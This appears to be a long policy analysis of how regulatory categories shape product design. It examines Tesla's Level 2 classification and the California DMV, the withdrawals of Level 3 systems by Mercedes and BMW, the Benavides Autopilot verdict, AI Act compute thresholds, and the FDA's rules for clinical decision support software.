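Medical devices in general provide better evidence that strict categories can suppress useful products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved some established types of device into a less strict class and left others where they were. The change led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, and severe adverse events did not increase. For devices that moved out of the strictest class, Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* puts the effect at about 2.3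 additional new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. He describes the safety results for this group as somewhat noisy, with "mixed signs".

Rogers's findings may not fully apply to AI, because they concern familiar types of device, and the FDA may well have picked ones it already thought safe. Rogers also found that severe events fell where firms faced more liability, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits partly replaced the FDA's review. If a developer of advisory software avoids review and also passes liability to a doctor, patients may have neither protection.

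### Cost, demand and technology

The invented designs A and B show how a legal category can affect a firm's costs without changing which design it builds. In the first version of that example, building B saved the firm 3.5 million dollars in compliance costs and liability. If A brings in 5 million more than B, the firm builds A despite the law. If B brings in more than A, the firm would have built B anyway. The law changes the firm's choice only if A brings in more than B, but by less than 3.5 million. People who think cost decides believe that few real choices fall in this range.

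Their view gets some support from the survey by Chappidi and Singh, in which only one of 17 cases involved legal concerns. That case also involved all five other kinds of problem in the survey, so the law may not have been decisive even there. But in five of the 17 cases, the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned the system, and it had not. More importantly, Chappidi and Singh asked why projects should stop, so the responses would not include a firm that quietly removes a feature to avoid regulation and then launches the product.

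Technology can also change a design in ways that look like a response to law. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor. Less training compute can mean lighter duties under some laws, but Epoch AI explains the drop without mentioning law. New methods for improving a model after its initial training let developers match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the initial compute. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and had no time to apply these methods to a larger model.

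If cost decides what firms build, the law should mostly affect how they describe it, and evidence from Hugging Face fits that prediction. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched 4.2 million cards on the site in September 2026, soon after the EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility. The statements were typically a sentence or a paragraph long and tended to address who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply, and one of those claims relied on a computing threshold that appears only in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines.

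The search would have missed developers who changed a model without mentioning the Act. The researchers read the messages developers attached to their changes, but not the changes themselves. Their results therefore show how seldom developers discuss the law in public, but not how often it influences them.

### Signs of a legal motive

Nobody can observe what a firm would have built without a law, but some patterns are hard to explain unless the law changed the design. In Japan, fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as cars get heavier, so a little extra weight can move a car to an easier target. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) compared the number of cars at the weights where the target drops with the number expected from a smooth distribution. It estimated that manufacturers had made 10 per cent of Japanese cars heavier in response to the rule,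 by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and the paper put the cost at roughly $1 billion a year. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers selling under American fuel-economy rules had adjusted their ratings to just qualify for better treatment.

Clustering is much harder to establish for AI models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted only around 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, too few for a smooth distribution. It also warns that techniques that save training compute could help developers avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. But those techniques also save money, so a firm may use them without considering the law. A strong model can also fall below the threshold because it relies more on computing after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI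 Governance* (2025) says that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it uses 10,000 times as much computing when it answers questions. A strong model just below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of avoidance. The absence of a cluster also proves little, since a cautious firm would stay well below the threshold.

A missing feature is suspicious if no engineering reason explains it, but outsiders seldom know enough to rule one out. The feature may have been expensive to support, or few customers may have used it. Liability and weak demand could each explain why some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 systems, which drive within set conditions and ask the human to take over when needed. Firms can also have several reasons. In a public discussion found by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0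 and 2.1 said they had withdrawn them to tidy up their range and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". Public explanations can be incomplete, too. When Stanford abandoned its language model Alpaca, which critics had accused of spreading misinformation, Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson mentioned only costs.

A design change is better evidence of a rule's influence if it comes soon after the rule changes and similar products under an unchanged rule stay the same. Rogers's study had such a comparison group. Ito and Sallee used a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009 for individual car models that beat a weight-based fuel-economy target. They knew how far each model was from qualifying beforehand, so they could study whether its maker improved the fuel economy or added weight.

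Without a comparison of this kind, the order of events can be misleading. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) describes a "cascade" of health products, including ChatGPT Health, that companies announced within days of the FDA's new guidance that January. Companies don't design such products in a few days, so the guidance can at most have affected when or how they announced them. Firms may also redesign a product long before a rule takes effect, and comparing products from just before and just after that date would then show no change.

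Internal documents can provide the most direct evidence. A memo might show that engineers preferred one design and lawyers insisted on another. But a memo that lists a lighter legal category among a design's advantages does not show that the firm would otherwise have chosen a different design. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also word their documents carefully, or discuss their reasoning only in conversations with lawyers that a court cannot see. These documents usually become public through litigation, so they overrepresent firms that behaved badly enough to be sued.

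### Where the four positions part

| Position | Does law change designs? | Are the changed designs safer? | Does redrawing a line help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms design around the law | Yes, to escape duties | Often not | Until firms find another gap |
| The lines work | Yes, as lawmakers intended | Yes, if the feature reduces harm and is hard to fake | Yes, if the new line tests for the feature itself |
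| The lines are too strict | Yes, by keeping useful functions out | No, because patients and customers lose better tools | Yes, if fewer products face strict duties |
| Cost decides | Seldom, beyond the description | The law makes little difference | Not much |

Gottlieb and the pessimists both think that firms change their designs to escape strict duties and that the public loses as a result. The pessimists think people lose the protection of those duties, whereas Gottlieb thinks they lose the better product. To decide who is right about a particular category, one would have to compare the harm its duties prevent with the benefit of the designs they discourage, not just show that firms had left the category.

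The FDA's relaxation of its rules in January 2026 partly tests the cost view. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, expects the change to open the way for AI that helps with diagnosis inside electronic records. These tools should now spread quickly if the old rules were the main obstacle, but not if the obstacle was cost or weak demand. However, the models are also improving fast, which would encourage hospitals to adopt them under either set of rules. Wider use also would not prove that patients were better off. Ranji warns that it could increase automation bias, and that new doctors who rely on the software for routine work may never fully learn to do that work themselves.

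## Cars: keeping the human driver responsible

A carmaker can keep a driving system in a less regulated legal category by telling the driver to watch the road. California requires permits and crash reports from companies that test automated cars, but not from companies whose systems only assist a driver. Both kinds of car may steer, brake and turn at junctions by themselves. They differ in whether the system or the driver has to notice hazards, and the manufacturer has a large say in which it is. Tesla has kept the system it sells to private owners in the less regulated category since 2020. In early 2026 Mercedes and BMW dropped systems that fell into the stricter one.

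### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its J3016 document. The level depends on how the car and the human share the work. One part of the work is steering and controlling speed, and another is watching for hazards and responding to them. J3016 calls these, together with smaller jobs such as signalling, the "dynamic driving task", which doesn't include choosing the destination. The fallback is a separate job, in which someone or something takes over or brings the car to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle.

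| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards | Fallback | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2 | System | Human, with some help from the system | Human | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Set conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

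A Level 2 car may detect a pedestrian and brake, but it stays at Level 2 because the driver must catch whatever it misses. Nobody can determine the level from the software alone, because J3016 assigns it according to the "production design intent", meaning what the manufacturer intends the finished feature to do.

California wrote this scale into its law. According to *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2022 bill, the state defines an autonomous vehicle as one that has technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring and that meets the SAE description of Level 3, 4 or 5. Starting at Level 3 makes sense because up to Level 2 a licensed driver has to watch the road, and traffic law already holds that driver responsible. From Level 3 the driver may look away, so somebody should check the system before the public relies on it.

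Above the line, a manufacturer needs one permit to test its cars and another to put them into general use, and only its employees, contractors or designees may act as test drivers. *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (Shekhawat and Kalia, 2022) reported that the manufacturer must also disclose every crash on public roads, even one that happened under manual control. Until 2026 it also had to report disengagements, when the automated mode switched off or the test driver took over. None of this applies below the line, so a firm whose customers are already trying out its software faces a steep threshold effect. To move up a level, it would have to replace those customers with its own test drivers or win approval for general use.

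### Tesla and the California DMV

In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers try a test version of what it sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drove on city streets. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, asked about it, Tesla replied on 20 November that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or unmapped roads, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a second letter, dated 14 December and quoted by the news site The Deep Dive, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system" (DDT is the dynamic driving task), so the final release would also be Level 2.

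Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public to expect Level 5 by the end of 2021. The DMV asked Tesla about this on a call in March 2021, according to a memo it later released (California DMV, 2021). CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla's engineers, said Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality. To move up a level, the cars would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions. The 824 cars in the trial had driven a total of about 153,000 miles. Tesla also told the DMV that it tracked when the feature failed or switched off, which Moore called "disengagements". Permit holders had to report this kind of data, but Tesla did not have to because it was developing a Level 2 system.

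Law professor William Widen and automated-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman disputed Tesla's classification that September in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They argued that a system's level depends on design intent. Under J3016, a Level 4 design on a test vehicle does not become Level 2 because a test driver supervises it. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which matches Level 4, where the car performs the whole driving task and the fallback without expecting a human to step in. On this reading, Tesla's customers were supervising an unfinished Level 4 system, and because they were driving their own cars, they did not qualify as the manufacturer's designees. Widen and Koopman concluded that Tesla had legally put autonomous vehicles into general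 use without a permit, rather than testing them.

The argument closes a loophole, because if a person in the driver's seat were enough to make a car Level 2, no company would need a permit to test with a driver. Uber tried this defence in San Francisco in December 2016, and the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS (2021), also thought California's testing rules covered FSD. But he noted that Uber's cars were on the road to develop its technology, whereas Tesla's were there mainly because their owners wanted to go somewhere.

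Tesla had a reasonable reply, since its website also said that unsupervised use would depend on much better reliability and on regulators' approval. The sentence about "no action" could therefore describe a future product. J3016 assigns levels to features, and the feature that customers received in 2021 required them to watch the road. Widen and Koopman answered that the letters discussed what the software could currently do and avoided the subject of intent. They also saw that Tesla might keep the software in beta indefinitely and never make the "final release" it had described. They added that if Tesla denied intending to build a Level 4 system, its advertising was misleading.

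The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether FSD fell under its rules for autonomous vehicles. It cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of outside experts. But the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, wrote to a state senator the same month that FSD was still outside the rules because it required a human operator. In May, Government Technology's *DMV Remains Mum on Safety Probe of Self-Driving Teslas* reported that the review had no completion date. Steven Shladover, a research engineer whose group at Berkeley advised the DMV, told the reporter that Tesla had made clear that its design intent was autonomous driving.

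The state acted on the advertising instead. California's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, which came out of the 2022 bill, forbids manufacturers to name or describe partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The DMV had been investigating Tesla's marketing since May 2021 and filed accusations in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department agreed in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (16 December 2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. But it reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

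The case relied partly on the same sentence about "no action required". Widen and Koopman had used it as evidence that the cars belonged in the stricter category, but the DMV treated it as a false statement about cars in the lighter one, because they could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published it and still cannot. The ruling came after four and a half years and limited what Tesla could call its system, but it did not change who could try out the software or what Tesla had to report.

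Tesla had already renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licences. Tesla had discontinued Autopilot itself in the United States and Canada in January. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that this pushed owners towards FSD, which Tesla was moving to a subscription at $99 a month. Tesla may have dropped Autopilot as much for commercial reasons as for legal ones.

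California then revised its definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 come close to Widen and Koopman's reading. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a car qualifies, the department may use any relevant information, including media reports and demonstrations by the manufacturer. California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2025) also strikes out an older passage that expressly excluded driver-assistance systems. A company that tells the public its cars will soon drive themselves now gives the DMV evidence for reclassifying them. Tesla could still reply that the same definition refers to a car "capable of operating" without monitoring, and it says its cars are not capable of this.

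The new rules also impose more duties on developers whose systems go above Level 2. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter permits, reporting and enforcement for all makers of autonomous vehicles, who must now present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV lightened one duty by replacing disengagement reports, which according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gave no meaningful insight into safety, with reports of failures that stop the system driving reliably. On balance, a developer probably has more reason than before to stay at Level 2, but a weaker defence if it promises more than that.

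Tesla made a larger concession in Europe, where it needed approval to sell the system. Germany's transport ministry said on 6 October 2026 that the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, and Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" there. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) found that the German web page was otherwise little more than a translation of the American one. Tesla and the ministry also agreed that the car may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent, compared with up to 50 per cent for the version approved in the Netherlands. In return, Germany will support approval across the EU. Unlike the new name, the speed cap requires Tesla to change the car's software.

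### Why Mercedes and BMW went back to Level 2

Many people in the industry think liability discourages carmakers from offering Level 3. A manufacturer can blame a Level 2 driver for failing to watch, but a Level 3 driver is entitled to read a book, which makes the manufacturer the natural defendant. If liability decides what carmakers build, its effect should be visible in the withdrawals of 2026.

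Mercedes was the first to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. Its Drive Pilot arrived there in the S-Class and the electric EQS in late 2023, as Dnistran recounts in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. It worked only on mapped motorways in places such as Germany, California and Nevada, in daylight and clear weather, and often only behind another car. American buyers paid about $2,500 a year, according to *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Mercedes raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, then left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026.

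BMW's Personal Pilot L3 arrived in March 2024 as a €6,000 option on the 7 Series. It drove on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. In February 2026 the German press reported that BMW would drop it from the new version of the car. The replacement is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. BMWBLOG found it priced at €1,450 on another model.

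Neither company gave liability as its reason in these reports. A BMW spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March that demand was too low for Level 3 to be profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged (S&P Global, 2026). TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the Mercedes decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers.

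Commentators are the ones who bring up liability. Particle.news' *BMW to Drop Level-3 'Personal Pilot' From 7 Series* mentions the heavier liability that Level 3 puts on manufacturers, but cites no statement by BMW. The research firm TechInsights, in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), also thinks weak demand only partly explains the decision. It emphasises the handover, in which a driver who has been watching a film must take control within seconds. In its view, BMW managed this problem without solving it. A failed handover would injure people as well as lead to lawsuits, so a cautious company would worry about it under almost any liability rule.

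The timing does not suggest a legal motive. Both companies knew who would be liable when they launched, and the rules did not change before the withdrawals. The EU's new product liability directive was approaching, but European carmakers had been strictly liable for defective cars since the 1980s. Mercedes is also still working on Level 3. WardsAuto reports that the company has moved engineers to a version for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and to a driverless Level 4 car. A company that mainly wanted to avoid responsibility for crashes would be unlikely to take it on at higher speeds.

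A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose the system drives 20,000 km in motorway jams over the life of a car, crashes once every 800,000 km, and each crash costs the manufacturer €40,000. These figures are invented, though the crash rate is close to that of American drivers in police-reported crashes. The expected liability is then €1,000 per car, compared with a price difference of €4,550 between BMW's two systems. Liability on that scale would reduce the profit on each sale, but it would not explain why so few buyers wanted the option.

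Liability may still have influenced the companies earlier, when they chose their systems' speed limits. UN rules have allowed Level 3 systems to drive at up to 130 km/h since 2023, but BMW limited its system to 60 km/h and Mercedes to 95 km/h. If fear of lawsuits kept the limits low, and the low limits made the systems unattractive, then liability partly caused the weak demand. But the sensors may not have been good enough for higher speeds. Only the companies' internal documents could show why they chose those limits.

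### The Benavides verdict

The argument that liability pushes carmakers down to Level 2 assumes that Level 2 protects them. A lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, tested that assumption. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee was supposed to be watching the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla should have won easily if Level 2 fully shielded the manufacturer.

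In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's third of the total losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. In the earlier formula, s was a third before punitive damages. With punitive damages, Tesla would pay nearly twice the total losses, even though the jury thought the driver was mostly to blame.

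Tesla may not have to pay that much. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief with other groups in July, arguing that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the losses.

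One verdict is weak evidence about the average case. Two California juries cleared Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023, and many victims never sue the manufacturer when there is an inattentive driver to blame. Level 2 classification probably does lower the share of harm that a carmaker can expect to pay for. But the protection is weakest where the manufacturer could foresee that drivers would stop watching the road, which is easier to prove if it advertised how little drivers need to do. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video from July 2026 in which a 93-year-old woman uses FSD for road trips and errands. Lawyers interviewed for the article said that the people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it, and that the marketing could expose Tesla to liability.

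### How well people supervise, and how often the cars crash

Supervised driving is safer than ordinary driving if the human and the machine catch each other's mistakes, but more dangerous if each relies on the other to do the work. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers would catch the machine's mistakes. On a closed track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour before encountering an obstacle it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one of them, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, because they expected the car to deal with it. This happened even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

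That is a serious problem for the idea behind Level 2, because most cars check only the driver's eyes and hands. But the experiment took place on a test track rather than a public road, and people may trust a car more when researchers are running the experiment. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 drivers on real journeys. After a month, those with a system that kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as when they began. The group was very small, but the change is consistent with automation bias.

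Distraction matters less if the automation prevents more crashes than it causes. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, looked for such a benefit in Nissan and BMW cars. It found that automatic emergency braking and similar features reduced crashes, but found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced them further. The systems it studied were older and simpler than today's FSD.

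Tesla advertises a much better result, saying on its German web page that the system is seven times safer than human drivers. According to a footnote, the comparison is with an estimated US average. Such averages can mislead even if every crash is counted correctly. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in towns, and drive 70 per cent of their miles in towns. Their average is 3.1. Now suppose a system is as safe as they are on each type of road, but its owners use it on motorways for 90 per cent of its miles. Its average is 1.3, so it looks more than twice as safe even though it prevents no crashes. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and drivers may take over just before a crash or switch the system off in bad weather. A fair comparison would use figures for similar cars on the same roads and count every crash in which the system was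 active shortly beforehand.

In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. It began with six reported crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. According to Osmonbekov, the agency will consider whether drivers had any warning or enough time to react. If they did not, even an attentive driver could not have kept the car safe in the way Level 2 assumes.

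The best safety records belong to cars well above the line. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of Waymo, Google's sister company, compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless taxi service with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The comparison covers similar streets, which removes much of the bias from road type, but serious crashes are rare, so the figure is uncertain. Insurance claims are a partial check, because claimants have no reason to spare Waymo. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Compared with recent human-driven cars with driver assistance, the reduction was still 90 per cent.

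Tesla's own robotaxis did far worse. In Austin they had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. *Fortune* calculated that this was about eight times the rate for American drivers. The gap is too large to be chance, but some of it reflects reporting, because operators of automated cars have to tell NHTSA about minor bumps that human drivers would never report to the police. Driving in Austin is also harder than average American driving, which includes a lot of motorway miles.

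These records undermine the assumption behind the lighter duties at Level 2, that a system doesn't need close oversight if a human must watch the road. But they don't show that moving Tesla's private cars to a higher level would make them safer. Waymo uses more sensors, restricts where its cars go and maintains them itself, and those choices may explain its results more than the legal category does. Level 3 has had too few users for anyone to calculate a meaningful crash rate.

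### Rules for supervised systems elsewhere

Other governments regulate the supervised system itself more closely than California does. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, applies in the EU and many other countries, though not in the United States. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that the car detects when the driver stops paying attention, gives increasingly urgent warnings, and brings itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. The regulation also forbids descriptions that exaggerate what the system can do. Because a carmaker in Europe must demonstrate these safeguards before it can sell even a Level 2 system, moving to Level 3 is a smaller step.

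Britain has attached more legal consequences to the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only after the government has authorised it, and a company is then responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. A manufacturer can still keep its car in the driver-assistance category by not applying for authorisation, but it will be a crime to market an unauthorised car as self-driving. The government said in 2025 that it expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

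China tightened its rules after three people died in a March 2025 crash of a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before the crash. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for these systems and to stop testing unfinished software on customers. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for supervised systems, which included checks on the driver's hands and eyes. It planned to apply the standard from 2027. The ban on testing with customers addresses the practice that Widen and Koopman had objected to in California, and it applies whatever automation level the manufacturer assigns to its system.

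## Medical software: advice a doctor can check

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some advisory software from the device rules, relying on doctors to check the advice. A doctor usually has time to examine the patient or look up a guideline before acting, whereas a driver supervising a car may have only a second or two to catch its mistake. But the doctor's check protects patients only if the doctor notices when the advice is wrong, and experiments show that doctors often don't.

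### The four criteria as design choices

The Act excludes a program only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline. Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, without relying mainly on the program.

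| Design choice | Can avoid the device rules | Falls under the device rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A radiologist's written report, or one blood glucose result | The scan itself, or readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| User | A doctor, nurse or pharmacist | A patient or carer |
| Form of output | A list of options or, since 2026, one recommendation if only one is appropriate | An instruction that replaces the doctor's judgement |
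| Explanation | Inputs, sources and test results that the doctor has time to consider | Undisclosed inputs, or a decision too urgent to review |

The rule on inputs depends on the form of the data the program receives. In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA treats a single glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A developer can leave the reading of a scan to a radiologist, or to image-reading software already legally on the market, and have its own program work from the written findings. This has a safety benefit, because a qualified person or a regulated device has already interpreted the image, but the program will miss anything the report leaves out.

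The choice of user matters even more. The FDA regards any program that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers as a device, whatever form the advice takes. If the same program gives its recommendations to a doctor, who then talks to the patient, it may be exempt.

Software that gives doctors a list of options is a medical device if they can't tell what the list is based on. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer tells doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see which facts the program took from the patient's record or which of them influenced the result.

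The FDA has nevertheless made the explanation easier to provide. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the program's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, in whatever detail suits the user, and warns against overloading doctors with information. That helps developers of language models, who can describe how they trained and tested a model but not the reasoning behind a particular answer. Congress also let the FDA bring an exempt program back under the device rules, after notice and a period for comment, if the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

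### One antibiotic program, two sets of guidance

The antibiotic program from the FDA's public briefing shows how much the form of output can matter. Under the FDA's September 2022 guidance, the program was a device if it named only one drug, because the agency regarded this as directing the doctor to a specific treatment. But the agency accepted a list of drugs, even a ranked one, so the developer could avoid review by keeping the same calculation and printing some less suitable drugs below the best one.

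The FDA's line was also hard to apply consistently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022) pointed out that alerts about dangerous drug combinations stayed exempt, although they usually give one specific warning and may concern an urgent decision. A group of developers, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA to rescind the guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the group wanted the agency to let exempt software recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop treating software as a device merely because the decision was urgent.

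In January 2026 the FDA gave the developers most of what they wanted on single recommendations, by promising not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Danzis and Dworkin (2026) point out in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". This makes the policy hard to apply to antibiotics, because several drugs can often treat the same infection, and the best choice may depend on allergies, local resistance and cost.

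A deeper problem arises if the program itself determines, for each patient, whether any alternative is appropriate. Suppose it wrongly rules out the drug the patient needs and presents another as the only option. The doctor will then have no list to prompt a second thought. The concession therefore removes the alternatives in some of the cases where a doctor most needs to see them.

It is uncertain how much protection a list gave in the first place. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of showing an AI system's output to clinicians. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when they saw a probability for each of seven diagnoses. A single figure for the chance of cancer did not help. This supports the FDA's original view that doctors do better when they see alternatives, though a probability for each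 diagnosis gives a doctor more information than a list of drugs does. But when the researchers made the system give faulty advice, it misled even experts, although they could see the alternatives.

### Sepsis alerts and urgent decisions

When the FDA tightened its policy in 2022, it had sepsis warning software in mind. Epic and Cerner, two large makers of medical records systems, had both built tools that warned hospital staff about sepsis, and the FDA had cleared neither tool. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke, told MedTech Dive that people had distinguished between diagnosing sepsis and predicting it. The 2022 guidance rejected that distinction by treating a risk score for a specific disease as the output of a medical device.

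The poor performance of Epic's sepsis tool was a good argument for review. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) summarised a study of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool missed 1,709 of those (67 per cent) and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The tool probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the tool was partly predicting what staff already suspected.

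The FDA also had a reason to treat sepsis differently from less urgent conditions, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency still holds this view. Under its 2026 guidance, a program can estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without being classed as a device, but it becomes a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms also remain devices. The developers' petition therefore failed on urgency. Although the FDA deleted urgent decisions from its explanation of what counts as a recommendation, software for such decisions now fails the separate requirement that the doctor be able to review the advice.

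There is less evidence that urgency makes people more credulous than the FDA's rule implies. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7 per cent of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong advice from an AI system. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors larger. The experiment was small, and estimating cells against a clock is much less stressful than treating a patient in shock. The FDA may still be right about emergencies, but testing its assumption on a hospital ward would be useful.

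Reclassifying sepsis tools did not quickly remove the bad ones. Before the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool in 2024, no hospital had publicly reported switching off such software to comply with the guidance, and the agency had announced no enforcement action against a hospital for using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original model in August 2025. Another 95, with 731 hospitals in total, had adopted a revised version Epic released in 2022.

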